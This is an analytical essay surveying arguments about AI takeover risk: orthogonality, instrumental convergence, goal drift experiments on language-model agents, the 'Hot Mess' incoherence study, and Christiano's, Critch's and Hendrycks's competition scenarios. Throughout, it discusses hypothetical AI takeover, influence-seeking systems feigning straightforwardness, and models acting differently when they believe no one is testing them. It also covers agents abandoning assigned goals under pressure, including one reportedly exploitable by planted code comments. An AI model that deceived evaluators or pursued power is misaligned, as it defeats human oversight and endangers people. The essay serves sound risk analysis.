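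One way to repair the argument would be to show that instrumental intelligence is enough for a loss of control. Chess programs already play far better than people, yet they have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and tries to get it. Müller and Cannon argue that the computer would have to step outside the problem it was given and consider what else was relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A system that could reason like the general could also consider whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

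Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. In the standard argument, the program can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts. He argues that a system choosing between goals needs some standard for comparing them, and until it switches, its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and would usually keep the one it had. It might switch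 if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

The same reasoning applies to the Go program's moral beliefs. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing everyone would lead to fewer wins at Go, the program will correctly reject the claim. If it means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program can believe the claim without caring about it.

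Häggström acknowledges that this reply could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and be compelled to act on. He doubts that all of these conditions hold, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular because it takes for granted that an AI can have a stable final goal.

Häggström shows why a system with a fixed goal would usually keep it, but Müller and Cannon doubt that a generally intelligent system would have such a goal. Humans are the only generally intelligent beings we can test this on, and they do revise what they care about. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also argues that some writers on AI risk defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then rely on it as a claim about what is likely.

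Still, revising its goals does not make a system safe. The new goals would have to be good for people, and Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. Häggström suggests thinking of an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. Such paths might end almost anywhere, all end at one point, end at a few points, or never settle. If there are a few endpoints, aligning the AI means starting it on a path that leads to a good one.

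### How much goal-directedness is useful?

Grace's main objection is that AI may not need the dangerous kind of goal-directedness to be useful. A true utility maximiser would take any good opportunity to advance its goal, but no physical system can do the calculations this requires, so every real agent falls short, and some could fall very far short. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do so, and nothing in its design would push it towards greater consistency.

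Companies would probably want more than this, because a system that accepts an objective saves someone from planning every step. But if strong maximisers tend to do things their users did not expect or want, users also have a reason to avoid them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts makes the same point about horses, arguing that an ordinary horse, which has goals of a sort, is probably worth much more than one that zealously optimises for something.

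A goal's time horizon also matters. A player who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their play. Grace notes that people often have goals for the next few years but rarely for the next hundred, so developers may have little commercial reason to train AI systems with very distant goals.

These are good reasons to doubt that a typical AI system would try to take over the world, but the standard argument doesn't depend on the typical system. AI Impacts claims only that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Its example is an AI whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue. Such a system could be very valuable to the company for a time while it built up resources and power and obeyed only laws that were too expensive to break. It would need to plan years ahead, not centuries, and could be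 as inconsistent as a person. Grace also concedes that the market would probably produce more goal-directedness than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on people who don't use the system.

### Gallow and Thorstad on instrumental convergence

Even for an AI with a lasting goal, instrumental convergence is open to doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He finds that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and make choices that give it more choices later. He does not find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe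 weakly at best.

A simple case shows why an agent might favour having more choices later. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can pick either of two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite will be behind the second door two times out of three. But an agent can keep its options open without taking control of anything, and its preference for doing so could be much weaker in a real decision than in this toy problem.

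Random desires are also a poor model of the AI systems that companies want to build. Money, computing power and continued operation help with running a business or winning a war, which people will ask AI to do. The case for convergence may therefore be stronger for useful goals than for random ones. It would then depend on what people ask for, and careful developers could change some of that, for instance by limiting how a system may pursue its task.

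David Thorstad, another philosopher, separates the claim that power helps with many goals from the claim that AI systems would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. His *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticises the mathematical results that some researchers offer as support for the instrumental convergence thesis. Money, for example, helps with most human goals, yet few people try to own everything. A defender of the standard argument can reply that people are held back partly by the law, rivals of similar strength and the effort involved, all of which a superintelligence might overcome more easily. That reply is fair, but it makes instrumental convergence depend on how much stronger the AI is than everyone else.

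### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could have superintelligent capabilities without building a single superintelligent agent. In his alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, many separate systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a component or checking someone else's design for faults. Each would have limited resources and would finish when it delivered its result. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

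Together the services could do anything a general agent could, but the collection as a whole would have no goal. People would decide what they wanted and choose among the plans the services offered. Drexler did not deny that someone could build a powerful general agent, but he thought doing so was unnecessary and expected advanced services to help people deal with any dangerous agents that appeared.

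The usual objection is that customers would pay for agents anyway. Grace lists several advantages an agent might have over a person using AI tools. There might be no tool that can do the same work. An agent that knows the purpose of a whole project can make better choices within each part of it. It also doesn't lose time passing work back and forth with a person. She expects this to matter most for quick tasks and fast-changing situations, and much less for a large scientific project, where a short wait for human judgement matters little. But agents are harder to trust, because nobody can be sure what they value.

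The demand for agents turned out to be real, and AI companies now sell language-model agents that customers leave to work through long tasks on their own. Like Drexler's services, many of these agents get a particular task and stop when it ends, but they plan their own steps and choose their own tools. A company could also build an agent out of narrow services, for example by connecting forecasting, planning and purchasing services and leaving them running to meet a revenue target.

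### The four premises without a fixed goal

Superintelligence does not require a fixed goal, and Drexler's services would be one way to reach it. Orthogonality also holds without one, since a very capable system could still have almost any goal at a given moment. But orthogonality is less informative about a system whose goals change with its instructions or its own reflection, because people would need to know whether all the goals it might come to have are acceptable. None of the premises requires a goal to be set before deployment. This matters mainly for prevention, because a test before release could easily miss a goal that the system later acquires from a user.

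The argument from instrumental convergence weakens most without a fixed goal. A system has a reason to protect its present goal only if it cares whether that goal will be achieved later. But it has reasons to stay in operation and gather resources even if its goal lasts only as long as its plan. An agent told to earn as much as possible this year has those reasons all year. A system that does not choose actions for their effect on any outcome has none of these reasons.

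The premise that a superintelligence could overpower humanity is about ability, which a system can have without a fixed goal. But using that ability would require a purpose that lasted as long as the takeover did. That might be only an afternoon, but if the takeover required ten years of secret preparation, one system, or a succession of them, would have to stick to the same purpose for ten years. Anyone who argues for the danger without assuming a fixed goal therefore has to suppose that the takeover would be quick, or find something else that could keep eroding human control for years.

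## AI systems with changing or inconsistent goals

An AI system may lack a fixed goal because its aims change while people are using it, or because its mistakes follow no consistent aim. Changing aims mainly make safety tests less reliable, since a system that behaves well in a test may be pursuing something else a few months later. Inconsistent mistakes are a problem for the standard argument about AI takeover, because a system that keeps losing track of what it is doing seems badly suited to taking over the world.

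### The value change problem

If an AI system's job is to serve people's values, its aims will change when those values do. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, and that people change them by reflecting, learning new facts and living through experiences they could not judge beforehand. She considers some of these changes legitimate and others illegitimate, depending largely on how far the person directed them. AI systems can increasingly influence such changes because they select what people read and advise them on what to do. The value change problem is to make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones.

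Ammann's example of an illegitimate change is the recommender system, the software that chooses what to show people online. It predicts what someone will like, but what it shows them also shapes their tastes, which can help make its predictions come true. The opposite danger is that people write down their values too precisely and then stop questioning them. For example, a school that judged itself only by exam results might stop asking what else education is for. An AI system that pursued such a measure very effectively could make it harder to notice what the measure left out.

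AI systems that change what people want pose a problem for intent alignment. An intent-aligned assistant could change what its operator wants over several years of giving advice, yet pass a test of intent alignment at the beginning and again at the end, because each test compares the assistant with what the operator wants at the time. If people have deeper values about how their other values should change, an AI system could hold to those, but people would first have to work out what they are. Ammann's standard of self-direction is a reasonable start, but it is hard to apply because parents, teachers and advertisers also change what people care about. She accepts that the line between legitimate and illegitimate change needs more work.

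### Aims that change on reflection

An AI system might also change its aims by thinking about them, as Müller and Cannon expect a generally intelligent system to do. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry et al., 2024) describes how ordinary problem-solving could lead to this. An agent on a long task has to notice when an approach is failing and consider the purpose behind it. A programmer who cannot fix a bug may ask whether the program needs that feature, and then whether the project is worth finishing. An agent that became very good at this kind of questioning might eventually question the values its developers had trained into it. If it would reject those values on examination, it would behave well only until it examined them.

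Lucassen and colleagues started language models on quadratic equations with a method that would not work and recorded when they switched to another. They also tested how stable the models' preferences were. More capable models stepped back from failing methods more effectively, but their preferences were less stable. The models were GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, which are now very old, and giving up on a way to solve an equation is very different from giving up a value. Still, it is plausible that the ability to step back makes preferences less stable, and this would be hard to train away because stepping back is useful.

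### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured a simpler kind of change, called goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the objective it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but did not order it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run. For example, a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2.

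When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch back. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, which produced more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

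To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own record, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

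Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal. Several models that had been steady on their own continued that drift. In the hardest test, which combined an inherited record with a change of goal after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the fund fully back in line with the right goal within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks.

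An agent that knows its goal but fails to act on it still has that goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) draws a related distinction between an agent whose goal has dropped out of its working text and one that still has the goal but no longer connects it to the things it refers to. The two failures need different repairs, and a single drift score cannot show which one has occurred.

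Some drift seems to come from values the model already has. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow across 12 consecutive programming tasks, and used comments in the code to argue against it. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted the other way, from security towards speed. Anyone who could edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security worry.

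Scores like these measure obedience, which is only part of safety. Many people would prefer a coding agent that insisted on security. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital simulation in which the agent was supposed to put insured patients first, so giving priority to the sickest counted as "drifting". They point out that steadier agents carry their own risk, because an agent can keep up a long deception only if it can hold on to a goal for a long time.

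In these experiments, the model behaved differently once enough text had built up in its context, even though the neural network itself did not change. A short test before release is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave after weeks of work, or after it takes over a task from another agent. A system that kept learning after release could change much more. Longer tests and monitoring during use would help with gradual drift, but a change that came from reflection might be sudden, and nobody can test for every situation that could prompt it.

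### "The Hot Mess of AI"

An AI system can also fail without moving towards any new goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate results scatter around their average. Incoherence is variance's share of the error:

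Incoherence = Variance ÷ Error.

Suppose a factory needs 100 valves and an AI agent places the order. The table gives the figures for three agents, where error is the average squared difference between the number ordered and 100.

| Valves ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 104 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 96 or 104, equally often | 100 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
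| 100 or 106, equally often | 103 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

An agent that always orders 104 valves when 100 are needed behaves as if it wanted four extra. An agent that sometimes orders 96 and sometimes 104 makes errors of the same size, but its errors do not suggest any aim.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a result of harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much more incoherent. Asking a model to think for longer usually reduced incoherence slightly,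 perhaps because the extra time allowed it to correct mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

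Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually cannot do this, because it cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post describes an imagined AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about systems that developers mistakenly train towards the wrong goal, because a very capable system would pursue that goal consistently.

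### Criticisms of the study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. An agent that should order 100 valves but orders 99 or 101 equally often would have an incoherence of 1, the highest possible, although each order would be off by only one valve. The critique also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that none of this supports predictions about superintelligence.

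In the discussion below *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated some implications, and they revised the post. They maintained that the link between longer tasks and incoherence is extremely robust. They also argued that high incoherence is good news even when a model is very capable, because any goal it wrongly pursued would be less likely to stay the same across its copies and over time.

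Two other critics question what the measure captures. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

There is a further problem for anyone who wants to apply the measure to takeover. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 but in the remaining run carries out a careful, patient plan to seize power. Count a harmless run as 0 and an attempted takeover as 1, and let *p* be the probability of an attempt. The average result is *p*, so

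Bias² = *p*², Variance = *p*(1 − *p*), Error = *p*, and Incoherence = 1 − *p*.

If *p* is one in 1,000, the incoherence is 99.9 per cent, even though the dangerous run is consistent from beginning to end. This is because the formula compares separate attempts, whereas a takeover would depend on consistency *within* an attempt. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. Their results are evidence against many copies of a model independently adopting the same wrong goal, but they are much weaker evidence about a single copy that runs for months.

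### Amodei's argument without a single-minded goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that AI systems are messy but thinks they could still be dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power, in favor of a more moderate argument. He thinks the claim wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and chooses its actions purely as means to that goal. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these characters.

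1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than human experts and can act on their own for long periods.
2. Training is unpredictable and produces strange behaviour for many different reasons.
3. Some of this behaviour will be coherent, focused and persistent.
4. Some of it will be destructive, on a scale that grows with the systems' abilities.

Therefore there is a real risk that AI systems will persistently behave in ways that threaten humanity.

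His examples do not require a model to have a goal like maximising paperclips. A model might have read so many stories about AI rebellions that it expects to rebel itself. It might conclude that humans deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game it can win only by eliminating everyone else. It might develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person. Even a desire for power could be part of a character the model has picked up, rather than the result of reasoning about how power would be useful.

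Amodei keeps the first and last premises of the standard argument. He expects AI systems far better than human experts, and thinks that millions of copies working together would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He infers the danger from odd behavior that AI systems have already shown in tests, rather than from instrumental convergence. This makes his argument more realistic about present models but ties it more closely to present methods. If developers found a reliable way to build AI with the character they wanted, premise 2 would fail, but orthogonality and instrumental convergence would be unaffected.

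His conclusion is also weaker, since he denies that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. Premises 3 and 4 also leave a gap, because some behaviour could be persistent and other behaviour destructive without any behaviour being both. His examples show that the combination is conceivable, but he does not estimate how often it would occur.

Some readers complained that hardly anyone holds the single-goal view he attacks, and *On the Adolescence of Technology* includes a debate about this complaint. His criticism applies better to the paperclip maximiser than to the premises that example illustrates. Instrumental convergence can apply to a system with many long-term goals, even if they sometimes conflict.

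Amodei also relies on consistency in premise 3. He says that AI systems become more coherent as they grow more capable, because longer tasks require it. This and Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks can both be true. A newer model may stay on course for much longer than an older one and still fail unpredictably.

He also answers two objections. The first is that good AI systems could keep bad ones in check, as people do with each other. He replies that companies use similar training methods and may build most systems from a few base models, so many could fail in the same way at once. The second is that companies would find the problem in tests before release. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was testing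 it. If a model acts differently under test, the tests could miss a bad character even if that character never changed.

### Accidents or an existential catastrophe?

An erratic chatbot is mostly a nuisance, because the person reading its answer can ignore it. An erratic agent with control over a laboratory, a power grid or a weapon could do great harm before anyone stepped in. The number of tasks matters too. If each of *N* independent tasks has a probability *p* of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one disaster is

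1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If an AI system has a one in a billion chance of error on each task and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a billion tasks is about 63 per cent. But copies of the same model may share a weakness, so the same unusual event could cause many of them to fail together.

A disaster of this kind would still usually fall short of an existential catastrophe. A reactor meltdown or a long blackout could kill many people and still leave most of the world able to recover. To threaten humanity's whole future, the harm would have to keep spreading after the AI system had stopped, as it could if an engineered disease escaped from a laboratory or a false alarm started a nuclear war. Even then, something would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Erratic AI could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe mainly where people had given it control over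 something already capable of causing one. Requiring human approval for the few kinds of action that could have such effects would remove much of this risk, if the reviewers had the time and knowledge to judge them.

A deliberate takeover would be harder for an inconsistent system. If it required 1,000 steps in sequence, and the system had a 99 per cent chance of sticking to the plan at each step, its chance of completing the plan would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Someone would probably also notice the abandoned attempts.

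That reasoning is sound for a system that cannot recover from its mistakes, but the result depends heavily on the chance of success at each step. If that chance is 99.99 per cent, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 90 per cent. Agents can also keep written plans and check their work, as organisations do to complete long projects even though their staff forget things. Several copies could compare plans before any of them acted, which would reduce random errors even when an action could not be undone.

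Companies are working hard to make agents more reliable because customers want to hand over longer tasks. One sign of this is the improvement from GPT-4o mini to the models that Menon and colleagues tested. They also cite a finding that the length of task models can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A counterargument from the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* is that such training reduces error in general and puts no particular pressure on the remaining errors to be consistent. This is a fair reason to doubt that unintended aims will become more common or more stable. It is less reassuring about a system that does acquire such an aim, because the planning and memory that keep an agent on an assigned task would also help it pursue an unintended one.

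A takeover might not require much consistency. One participant in the same discussion points out that a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent one even if it were less coherent, provided its advantage in ability were large enough. Inconsistency therefore protects people best against systems that are only slightly more capable than they are. It offers no protection when the harm doesn't depend on any person or AI following a plan, for example if companies keep copying and funding whichever systems spread most successfully.

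## Competition and selection among AI systems

A group of people can bring about an outcome that none of them wants. Everyone who fishes a lake may want the fish to survive, but if one boat held back, the others would take what it left. So everyone keeps fishing until the fish are gone. Several arguments about AI risk have the same structure. They are attempts to predict where competition would push a society of people and AI systems, even if nobody in it wanted that outcome.

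### Measurable goals and influence-seeking

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two scenarios of this kind. He thinks they are more realistic than one in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

In one scenario, AI systems would improve society's pursuit of easily measured goals much more than its pursuit of anything else, because they can test enormous numbers of strategies. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob judge whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants cannot work by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their control over resources.

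In Christiano's scenario, people would give AI systems measurable targets, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, as substitutes for what they want. For a while they would notice when a substitute failed, and correct it. As the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI systems to make the corrections too, and those systems would have measurable targets of their own. Eventually, a police force might cut complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers deceived them about what their money achieved. Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a while.

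In Christiano's other story, training produces systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and strengthens those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. If developers respond by trusting whichever systems seem most straightforward, they give influence-seeking systems an incentive to seem so. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Because training changes a system in small steps, the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending.

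If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster made many automated systems fail together. Once society could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have nothing more to gain from cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The researcher Carl Shulman has complained that accounts like these lead readers to imagine a future without robot armies, although by then every competitive army would be robotic. This scenario may start slowly, but it can still end in a takeover.

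Of Christiano's two stories, only the one about influence-seeking systems requires AI with aims of its own that conflict with people's. In the story about measurement, the systems could pursue exactly the targets people gave them. Christiano presents both as results of failing to solve intent alignment, and in many cases he is right. If a police chief wanted to reduce crime, an assistant that tried to do what the chief wanted would warn that the crime figures no longer measured crime. But measurement can also go wrong with intent-aligned AI if the people in charge want the wrong thing. A chief whose promotion depends on the figures may care more about them than about crime, and an intent-aligned assistant would then help to improve the figures.

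### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines that technology companies start selling software that advises managers. The advice is so good that managers let the software run their staff directly, and companies that hold back lose business to more automated rivals. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually firms in mining, construction and manufacturing form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. Software and robots replace the workers, who leave with generous payments.

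Goods become so cheap that regulators, who judge companies largely by whether they harm consumers, have no case to bring. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone is sure that the companies don't, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, and humans die out.

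Critch calls the process behind this story a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, in which different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. The production web works the same way. In one version of the story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. A much faster version takes little more than a year. All the versions end the same way because the companies that produce fastest displace the others.

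Shutting down one company, or aligning one company's AI, would therefore change little. Critch thinks people would also have to reduce competitive pressure or find ways for rivals to cooperate. He notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and he does not claim that all such processes are harmful.

The production web scenario also depends on people being unable to reverse it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could easily stop anyone who tried to replace them. AI systems that opposed the change would be doing almost everything in the world.

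### Christiano's reply to Critch

In the discussion that followed Critch's essay, Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would end up maximising production. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade within the production web and invest heavily, but would eventually spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If air and water were running short, its AI would try as hard to secure them as other systems tried to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain it to the board. Christiano concluded that the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned.

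Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his version, the AI chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board would like all the others to slow down but cannot make them do so.

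A simple game shows why. Suppose companies X and Y each decide whether to keep the meetings. In each cell, the first number is X's result and the second is Y's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Y keeps the meetings | Y drops them |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps the meetings | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| X drops them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

X does better by dropping the meetings whatever Y does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if Y keeps them and 2 instead of 1 if Y drops them. The same is true of Y, so both drop the meetings and get 2, when both could have had 3 by keeping them. New directors would face the same payoffs and make the same choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual ways out are to change the payoffs or to make an agreement that both sides can enforce.

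Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a textbook case of misalignment. That part of the dispute is mostly about the definition of misalignment. Their more substantial disagreement was about how much a company or country would lose by continuing to look after people.

Christiano thought that an owner who spent some income on human needs would lose very little. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while this owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on those needs. He estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share falls by only about a third. Critch thought that ignoring human values could bring a much larger advantage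 early on, when companies that cut corners might get ahead and others would copy them to keep up.

Shulman added that a few governments have most of the world's power, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger, and that the leaders would have every reason to prevent it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

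Christiano has the better argument about how the story ends. Companies whose AI systems really cared about their shareholders would not let the shareholders suffocate. Critch has a good explanation of how the systems could stop caring, which is that competition rewards boards that supervise less. Rohin Shah suggested, and Critch agreed, that the story needs failures of both coordination and alignment, and would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either one.

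### Variation, retention and differential success

Critch describes companies that choose to automate because their rivals do. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a more general argument, in which the systems that spread need not be the ones anybody would choose. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

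1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads more or less depending on those traits, even if it has no genes. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers copy code, reuse data and imitate successful rivals. Some systems also attract far more users and money than others. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI, and that only the strength of its effect is uncertain.

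He then argues that selection will tend to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company could tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so in the long run it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, an AI system that has become part of a hospital's daily work is more likely to be in use next year than one that is easy to switch off.

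Animals often help each other, so selection does not always produce selfishness. Hendrycks replies that most of the reasons animals help each other would not apply between AI systems and people. Animals that exchange favours benefit only while each has something to offer, and he gives the example that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Helping relatives can spread an animal's own genes, but AI systems have more in common with one another than with humans.

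Unlike the standard argument, Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly against competing AI systems, because they would not waste effort on a pointless goal. Selection would favour whatever traits helped a system to spread, and those could change with the market.

Yet the three conditions are very easy to meet. Hendrycks himself lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve, so meeting the conditions does not by itself make something a threat to humanity. He argues that AI systems differ because they could act for themselves, unlike cars, and eventually do without people, unlike political parties. That distinction is fair, but it means that most of the danger comes from what AI systems can do, and we can learn little about that from the three conditions alone.

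His historical evidence is similarly limited. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, while later, more capable systems learned for themselves in ways their developers do not fully understand. Competition clearly led developers to accept less transparency in return for better performance. That shows how an undesirable trait can spread alongside a useful one, but it is weak evidence that AI systems will become selfish.

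### The strength of selection

Suppose that 1 per cent of deployed AI systems belong to a type that ignores some safety rule. If this type grows at a rate *g* per period and all the others grow at a rate *h*, then after *n* periods

(share of this type) ÷ (share of the others) = (1 ÷ 99) × ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*))^*n*.

The type reaches half of all systems when this ratio equals 1, so

*n* = ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*)).

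If the type grows by 12 per cent per period and the others by 10 per cent, it takes about 255 periods to make up half of the total. If it grows by 50 per cent and the others still grow by 10 per cent, it takes about 15.

| Periods | Share at 12% against 10% | Share at 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 83% |
| 255 | 50% | almost 100% |

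Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but the cases pose very different problems. With the small advantage, the type would make up only about 6 per cent of all systems after 100 periods. With the large advantage, it would grow from a share that a regulator might overlook to a majority in only about ten periods.

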